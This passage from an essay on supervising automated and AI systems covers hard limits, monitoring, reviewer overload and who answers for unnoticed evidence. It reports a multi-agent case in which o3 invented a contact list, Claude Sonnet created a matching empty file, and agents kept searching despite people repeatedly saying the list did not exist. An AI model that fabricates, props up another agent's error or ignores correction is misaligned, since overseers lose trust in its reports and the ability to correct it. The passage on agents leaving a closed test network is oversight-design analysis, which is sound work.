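An automatic limit on what a system can do works even if no one notices a fault. Knight's unwanted positions, counting both purchases and short sales, grew by an average of $148 million a minute. At that pace, an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would have halted the router in under a second. A stop at $100 million would have triggered after about 40 seconds and left a loss of perhaps $7 million instead of more than $460 million. A person watching the position on a screen would barely have had time to react by then.

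Srikumar and Nguyen object that limits protect only against failures somebody predicted, which is partly true. Whoever sets a limit has to foresee the kind of harm but not its cause, so a cap on Knight's positions would have worked even if nobody remembered Power Peg. But a limit won't stop a harmful action that looks like a permitted one. Loan software has to be able to refuse people, so no limit on what it could do would have helped the nurse.

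Limits can also fail unnoticed, as the supposedly closed network for Anthropic's security tests did. A company that relies on a limit should monitor the limit itself. For a closed network, a small program could try to reach an outside website every few minutes and raise an alarm if it succeeded. This is far easier than working out from an agent's trace whether the agent has left the network.

Tight limits make a system less useful. Reid and colleagues found that companies which let agents deal with outsiders mostly confine them to narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering standard questions from a handbook. This gives the companies more control but leaves the agents less able to solve unusual problems. A cap can also stop a system that is working properly. At Knight, a limit set too low would have cut customers off from the market on busy days.

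Some limits make supervision more effective instead of replacing it. A bank could let an agent prepare large payments but hold them for an hour before sending them. The delay gives a supervisor time to respond to an alarm and cancel a mistaken payment before any money is lost. At Knight, where a delay of a few seconds could have ruined a customer's trade, a cap would have been more practical.

### Who is responsible for evidence that nobody found

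After an accident, a log can prove that the evidence existed, but not that anyone could reasonably have found it. Suppose a reviewer approves 400 requests in an eight-hour day, and one of them sends customers' files to the wrong address. An investigator who opens that request sees the mistake immediately, but the reviewer had an average of only 72 seconds for each request.

It seems unfair to blame the reviewer for failing to do something that nobody could do reliably. But if responsibility ended there, a company could protect itself by giving its reviewers so much to read that they never found anything. A fairer approach is to ask who could have made the evidence easier to find:

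| Why nobody found the evidence | Who could have changed that |
|---|---|
| The reviewer had a clear alarm and enough time, but didn't look | The reviewer |
| There were more cases than reviewers could check | The managers who decided how many agents and reviewers to have |
| The display or log left out the decisive fact | The provider, or whoever chose what to record |
| The evidence went to people who had no instructions to act on it | Whoever designed the procedure |
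| No practical search would have found it | Whoever decided to run the system despite that risk |

The SEC's case against Knight fits this approach. Individual employees had received the 97 e-mails, but the SEC brought its case against the firm and criticized its controls and procedures.

The AI Act leaves more room for argument. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have "reason to consider" that using it may present a risk, but it isn't clear whether evidence in a log that nobody has read gives them such a reason. Companies would have an incentive not to look if unread records never counted, but counting every record would make them responsible for knowing things that no staff could have discovered. A reasonable compromise would be to count whatever the company's monitoring was supposed to bring to someone's attention, and to judge separately whether that monitoring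 was adequate. The duty to give supervisors the "necessary support" could be the basis for judging the monitoring, since someone with 72 seconds for a three-minute task doesn't have that support.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents share the work. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in mid-2025 in which OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, then created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The error began with o3's invention, but it would have done little damage without the empty file and the agents' failure to accept correction.

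In other cases there may be no decisive mistake, which Reid and colleagues call "diffuse causation". For example, the lender might use three agents. The first shortens each application to the required fields and so omits the nurse's maternity leave. The second correctly reports a gap in her earnings, and the third correctly applies the rule about unbroken earnings. A complete log would show that each agent followed its instructions.

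Reid and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance who will answer for the system, instead of searching the log for a culprit afterwards. This works only if that person has the power to stop the agents, reduce their workload or hire more reviewers, because otherwise the company has only chosen whom to blame.

Blame may not be appropriate for faults that no practical search would have found, but the nurse or the customer has still suffered a loss. The company could owe compensation even if nobody was careless, because it chose to run the system and benefits from it. It would then have a financial reason to find out how many faults its supervisors miss. But this liability could discourage companies from using systems that make fewer mistakes than people do, unless they also have to pay for people's mistakes.
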